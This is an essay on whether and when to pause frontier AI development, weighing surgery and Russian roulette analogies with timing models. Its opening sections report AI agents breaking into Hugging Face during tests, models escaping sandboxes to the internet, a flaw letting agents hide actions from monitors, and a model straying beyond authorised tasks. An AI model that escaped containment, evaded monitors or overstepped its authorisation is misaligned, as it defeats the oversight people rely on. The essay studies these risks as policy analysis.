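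In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of the leading companies described this trap. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs to, but they didn't ask anyone to stop.

During a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. More pauses followed.

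| Month | What stopped | What led up to it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | some training of OpenAI's latest models | the Hugging Face break-in | two weeks |
| August | Anthropic's outside hacking tests and some riskier training | its models had breached three organisations during tests | several weeks for the training |
| September | training of OpenAI's most capable models | a research model got onto the internet | 11 days |
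| September | the planned October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | it didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks | version 6.2 was out by late November |
| November | the main training run for Anthropic's next model | no incident | at least six weeks |

OpenAI gave the length of its first pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

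We know most about the 11-day pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. In an earlier review, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it has patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but notes that the two groups had not checked this.

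This gives some support to Bostrom's idea that people learn quickly once they have the real system to study. But the fixes were to the containment, and nobody has claimed that the 11 days made the models less likely to try to escape.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower progress in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also pointed to the Hugging Face break-in and proposed checkpoints instead of an open-ended pause. A model that reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could go further.

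In November, Amodei announced that he was delaying the next model's main training run until January to make the model more secure and more likely to behave as intended. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, that more than 100 staff are moving to safety and related work, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

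A six-week delay changes little by itself. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, six more weeks would lower a launch risk of 50 per cent by about 0.6 percentage points. If the launch really came six weeks later, the extra deaths would do as much harm as a 0.14-point increase in that risk. The delay therefore passes Bostrom's test, though the staff it frees may matter more than the extra time.

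### Did anyone follow?

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become, but this idea for future rules doesn't commit them to a delay now. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October. Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, also records OpenAI's release of Astra 6.2. These releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they can't be a reaction to it, but there is little sign that any developer held back a model because a rival had.

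Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also asks for laws. Anthropic now bars each new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, and regulators who can block a model that lacks adequate safeguards. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the regulators, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Bostrom's list includes a similar worry about regulation that adds paperwork without reducing the danger.

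The US government has so far preferred promises to laws. On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, outside audits and risk reviews, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order from the same day, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Despite its title, it is not a decision to launch. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order puts no duties on companies, though it starts work on a new legal definition.

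In October the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials and gave it 120 days to report on the risks of AI and of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter includes considering whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. Neither the report nor such a requirement would slow a launch.

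### Would China take the lead?

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely, for example by training on the output of American models and copying methods that have already worked. The article compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind the leader.

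If American companies kept building models but tested each one for six more months before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead but, according to the article, probably not eliminate it.

With a lead of six and a half months over China, the United States could pause on its own for months, but not for the 9.4 years in Bostrom's main example. If Chinese progress stayed the same, the lead would last 13 months if American progress halved and six and a half months if it stopped completely. The lead would last longer if China also slowed down because it had fewer new models to copy.

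### The case for a long halt

Some people think that even a decade might be too short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Its reasons are that AI won't stop at the human level, that it will very probably pursue goals nobody intended, and that people couldn't survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals. But MIRI thinks a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent this.

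If MIRI is right, a brief pause makes no sense. Under Bostrom's timing model, too, it is best to wait for decades when a launch today would almost certainly fail and safety work is slow. MIRI and Bostrom also disagree about future generations, but much of their dispute is over how dangerous a launch would be and how fast that could change.

The AI Futures Project, whose risk figures Gan borrowed, also wants a long slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. The American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

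In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest what America could do in the meantime. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, with auditors to check, and limit the share that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They say this is probably not enough to prevent a takeover by AI, and want governments to use the year to agree on a longer delay.

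Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would restart development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. His plan addresses the displacement worry, but it depends on American officials recognizing whether the talks have failed or are just slow before their lead of a few months runs out.

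## What the surgery and roulette analogies can establish

Public arguments about pausing AI often begin with an analogy. Critics of the AI companies compare a launch to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. The first analogy makes launching seem obviously wrong, and the second makes it seem obviously right.

### How an argument by analogy works

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold between different things. An argument by analogy infers that if two things are alike in some known ways and one has a further feature, the other probably has it too. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might have living things on them, as the Earth does, because they also orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

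The similarities Reid cited were real, but he had little reason to think that moons had anything to do with life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to explain the work of Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science. Hesse listed the features of the two things in two columns and asked whether the known features in the first column help cause the feature being inferred. She also required that the second thing not lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, can be created and destroyed.

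In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) similarly requires an argument from analogy to state a clear relationship between the known features and the feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think that this relationship could hold in the new case.

Court cases show why this is better than counting similarities. In 1932 British judges held a drinks manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a faulty crane couldn't rely on the principle, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane resembles a bottle of ginger beer about as much as a lift does, so counting similarities wouldn't explain why the courts treated the two cases differently.

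Even a good analogy gives limited support. In a review of Bartha's book, Kenny Easwaran says that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. His description fits the argument about superintelligence.

### Russian roulette

A person who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver has a 17 per cent chance of dying. If he survives, his life is neither longer nor better than if he had not played, so the highest acceptable risk under Bostrom's go/no-go rule is zero.

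In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy say that even the safer kinds of AI they prefer amount to playing Russian roulette with humanity, "but with a live round in almost every chamber". They believe that controlling an AI that keeps improving itself is impossible in principle. They conclude that people should pause now, since "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence".

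The roulette comparison is right that the loss would be sudden and final, and that no law of nature forces anyone to take the risk. But it leaves out the possible benefit, since Russian roulette offers survivors no prize and the technology might save many lives. Suppose that players have 40 years left on average and that everyone who survives the game gets extra years of life. With one bullet in six chambers, the game raises life expectancy if the prize is more than eight years. With five bullets, the prize has to be more than 200 years. If the prize raised survivors' remaining years to 1,400, even the five-bullet game would give players an expected 233 years, compared with 40 for refusing to play.

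So if all that matters is how long people now alive can expect to live, a very high risk isn't enough to justify Hunt and Yampolskiy's conclusion. But they also say, following the philosopher Toby Ord, that we should consider humanity's whole future, which could last for billions of years. Someone who accepts that has good reason to refuse the five-bullet game, whatever the players could win.

Bostrom's model can also support a refusal. He notes that if the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves practically nothing, the best choice is never to launch. If every chamber were loaded, no prize would help, and an operation that kills every patient is an execution. (Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares consider superintelligence far worse than a death sentence for all humanity. He adds in a footnote that American prisoners survive an average of about 22 years after an initial death sentence,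 and that only 16 per cent of the sentences are carried out.)

### Whose finger is on the trigger

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses roulette to make a different point. *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, quotes him in 2024 as objecting to private companies playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell said at a summit in New Delhi that governments which allow this are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty".

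In Russell's version of Russian roulette, the player points the gun at everyone rather than just himself, and he stands to make money. That would be wrong even if the survivors benefited.

Bostrom cites Russell's 2024 remark among the comparisons he considers misplaced. But the surgery analogy doesn't answer it, because a surgeon also needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. Bostrom's objection counters the claim that the gamble has no upside, but doesn't address the complaint that the wrong people are taking it.

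The two analogies also lead people to expect different standards of proof. ITU reports that Russell wants mathematical proof that an AI system won't cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on bioweapons. Hunt and Yampolskiy say that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when so much is at stake. That standard is sensible for a revolver, because anyone can open the cylinder and check, and nobody dies in the meantime. But no surgeon can prove that a patient will survive, and a patient who waited for proof would die of the disease. People therefore have to settle whether waiting for proof does any harm before they decide how much to demand.

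### The heart patient

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery he can expect to live for several more months, with a slowly rising chance each day of a fatal heart attack. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds he gets many more years in better health. Hesse's two columns would look like this:

| The heart patient | People now alive |
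|---|---|
| will die of the disease without surgery | will die of age, illness or accident without a launch |
| could die on the operating table | could die in a failed launch |
| could gain years of better health | could gain a much longer and better life |
| might find a more skilful surgeon by waiting | might get a safer technology by waiting |
| *may be wise to accept a high risk* | *may be wise to accept a high risk* |

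The first four rows are clearly connected to the last one because they are the reasons a sensible patient might agree to the operation, so the analogy passes Bartha's first test. The surgery analogy also shows, without any mathematics, that refusing a dangerous technology isn't automatically safe, which the roulette analogy obscures.

The surgery analogy is a poor guide to timing because the patient has only months to live. Suppose he has six months left on average and a successful operation would give him 17 and a half years, which is 35 times as long. The 1,400 years in Bostrom's model are also 35 times the 40 years that people have now, so in both cases going ahead is better than never doing so if the risk is below 97 per cent. But suppose the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year. Under the timing rule, the patient should have the operation at once if its risk is below 92 per cent,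 whereas people with 40 years left should launch at once only if the risk is below 19 per cent.

The difference arises because the patient, unlike most people alive today, can't wait for surgeons to improve, since he has only about a one-in-seven chance of surviving another year. The heart patient illustrates well whether to take a gamble with these odds, but is misleading about when to take it. A better comparison for timing is someone with a small aneurysm, who usually has years to decide.

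### Where a launch differs from an operation

An analogy can survive many differences, provided they don't affect the reason for its conclusion. Several of the differences here do.

A heart patient decides for himself whether to have surgery. His consent is a moral premise that no change to p, g or m0 can replace. He can also tell the doctor how he feels about risk. But a launch puts everyone at risk, so somebody has to pick one level of risk aversion for all of them, and the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on that choice.

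Surgeons also have a track record. If 20 of a surgeon's last 100 patients died, the true risk is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so p and g are guesses. This uncertainty makes it more valuable to wait and learn, if there is any way to learn without launching, but it doesn't by itself make the gamble worse.

If an operation kills one patient, the others are still alive and the surgeon can stop operating. A failed launch would leave no such chance to stop, and it might end the human race. As the example of killing 97 per cent of humanity by lot showed, this difference matters mainly to someone who cares about future generations or about whether anyone survives at all.

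Failure could also be worse than death. An operation can leave a patient alive in a condition he would never have chosen, and a badly designed superintelligence, or a tyrant in control of one, might do that to everyone. Bostrom's formula gives a failed launch a value of zero. If one failure in ten had a value of minus 1,400 good years instead, the go/no-go cut-off would fall from 97 to 88 per cent, and the best wait in the main timing example would rise from 9.4 to 10.3 years. If every failure were that bad, the cut-off would be 49 per cent and the best wait nearly 16 years.

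### Other treatments

A heart patient might ask about drugs before agreeing to surgery. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly suggests alternatives to superintelligence, namely gene therapy, cancer vaccines, specialised AI tools for medical research, and brain preservation (storing the brains of people who die in the hope that later medicine can revive them). The article argues that sick and dying people very likely have a better chance of survival if humanity backs away from superintelligence.

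That claim depends on the book's premise that a launch would kill everybody. If it would, even a 5 per cent chance of a cure from ordinary medicine is better than launching. But in Bostrom's main timing example, people who wait 9.4 years have a 64 per cent chance of getting the long life, which ordinary medicine would be unlikely to match.

Better medicine also affects the timing by raising s, the yearly chance that it delivers the long life without a launch. Brain preservation would affect the timing by making death during the wait less final. If everyone who died while waiting had an even chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 8 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance of revival, the best wait would be about 10.5 years. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so even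 a one-in-ten chance may be too optimistic.

### The racing surgeon

Patients usually assume that a surgeon would tell them to wait if waiting were better. Russell doubts that AI companies are in a position to give such advice. According to Bove, Russell believes that the heads of the main companies all want to "disarm", but that none can do it alone, because competitors would take the company's place and its investors would throw out the chief executive.

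A small change to the timing model shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a developer would die in a failed launch like everyone else, but cares only about being the first to succeed. Each year there is some chance, with a yearly rate h, that a rival gets there first. To this developer, losing the race is as bad as dying, so h is simply added to the death rate:

p* = (m0 + h) / (m0 + h + r)

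If the developer has no rivals and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, it launches once the risk falls to 19 per cent, the same as in the main example. If it has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing the race, it launches once the risk falls to 42 per cent. If that chance is one in five, it launches at any risk up to 70 per cent.

Few developers can be that single-minded, and some would presumably be glad if a competitor cured ageing. But the calculation doesn't depend on anyone being reckless or ignorant of the danger. A patient who learned that his surgeon was in such a race would be wise to have someone else set the date of the operation. Similarly, Russell wants governments, rather than developers, to decide when to launch.

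### The analogy rebuilt

Suppose a surgeon wants to operate on all eight billion people at once. Nobody has tried the operation on a human. Most of the patients feel fine and have decades left, though some will die this week. If the operation works, they will live 1,400 years on average, and if it fails, they will all die. Other researchers are looking for a drug that would do the same job, and a rival surgeon is preparing to operate too.

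The table adds these features one at a time. In every row, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the future is not discounted.

| Version of the operation | Best wait | Risk when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| One heart patient with six months left | none | 50% |
| Everyone, with 40 years left on average and a constant death rate | 9.4 years | 19% |
| The same, but with few deaths at first and more as people age | 15 years | 10% |
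| Also counting humanity's future as much as the patients' long lives | 19.5 years | 6% |
| Also with an even chance of an equally good drug within 35 years | just over 20 years | 6% |
| The date chosen by a surgeon with a one-in-five yearly chance of losing the race | none | 50% |

(The rows that count humanity's future assume a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year.)

In the rebuilt analogy, the patients should wait about 20 years and then have the operation, at about a third of the risk in Bostrom's main example, even though the racing surgeon wants to start immediately. This differs from both original analogies, since the dying heart patient should have the operation today and a sensible person would never play roulette.

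The case for waiting 20 years depends on safety work going reasonably well. If that work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best wait is still about 19 and a half years, even when we count humanity's future (and leave out the drug), but the risk at that point is 41 per cent. Most people would probably reject that risk, and with reason, because the calculation, like Binder's rule, gives no value to the generations who would live if the operation never took place.

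None of the rows includes consent, so a favourable date gives the surgeon no right to begin.

### Do metaphors change people's minds?

The comparison people hear can affect which policies they favor. In experiments published in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city and then suggest what to do about it. Some reports described crime as a beast preying on the city, and others as a virus infecting it. People who read about a beast were more likely than those who read about a virus to suggest policing and punishment, and less likely to suggest social reform.

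Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, and found no such effect. They added a version of the report without either metaphor, and in some experiments they also asked people for their views before they read it. People supported law enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor still made a difference. They also found that public opinion about crime had shifted since their earlier work, which can make such effects harder to detect.

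So a single word can probably sway some people's judgement under some conditions, but the effect may be small or unreliable. Applying these results to surgery and roulette is itself an argument by analogy. The beast and virus metaphors came with the same facts about the city, whereas surgery and roulette differ in their facts, because only surgery includes a fatal disease. Someone who changes their mind after hearing the surgery comparison may have been manipulated, or may have remembered that people will die without the technology. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same death rates, benefits and odds, and change only the name of the gamble.

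### Should explicit models replace the analogies?

Perhaps people should drop the analogies and argue about the models instead, because a model can fail in a way that everyone can see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones draws the distinction that people judge an analogy by how similar the two things are, but judge a model by how well it accounts for the evidence.

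Using one model for several things works when people can test the model. Electricity flowing through a wire and water flowing through a pipe follow equations of the same form, and engineers can measure both. Bostrom's go/no-go rule can also describe the heart patient, roulette or a launch, depending on the numbers used. But nobody can yet check the numbers for a launch against past launches, so the model is still partly an analogy. Its single decision maker, single moment of risk and value of zero for failure all fit surgery very well.

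The opposite conclusion is that models are no better than analogies, because their parameters bring in the same choices. This is partly right. Leaving a consideration out of a formula has the same effect as setting it to zero. Bostrom's simple timing model leaves out medical breakthroughs, future generations, fates worse than death and rivals, though he discusses better medicine and competition elsewhere in the paper. He also counts a death caused by the launch the same as a death from old age. A reader who sees only the resulting table may not notice that he made these choices.

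Still, a reader who notices the missing term can add it and calculate its effect, as in the table of the rebuilt operation. The surgery analogy alone doesn't allow this. Some of the effects are hard to guess. The possibility of another treatment sounds like a strong objection to surgery, but in that table it delays the operation by only about a year. Replacing a patient who has six months left with people who have 40 years left delays it by more than nine years, even though this hardly seems to change the analogy.

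Analogies are better for finding what a model has left out. People who would never question a mortality parameter will ask whether the surgeon has done the operation before, whether he gets paid whatever the outcome, and whether the patient consented. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory. He didn't claim this proved that metal points would also attract lightning, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." With a launch, the experiment itself could cause the catastrophe, so people have to learn as much as they can beforehand from the questions an analogy raises.
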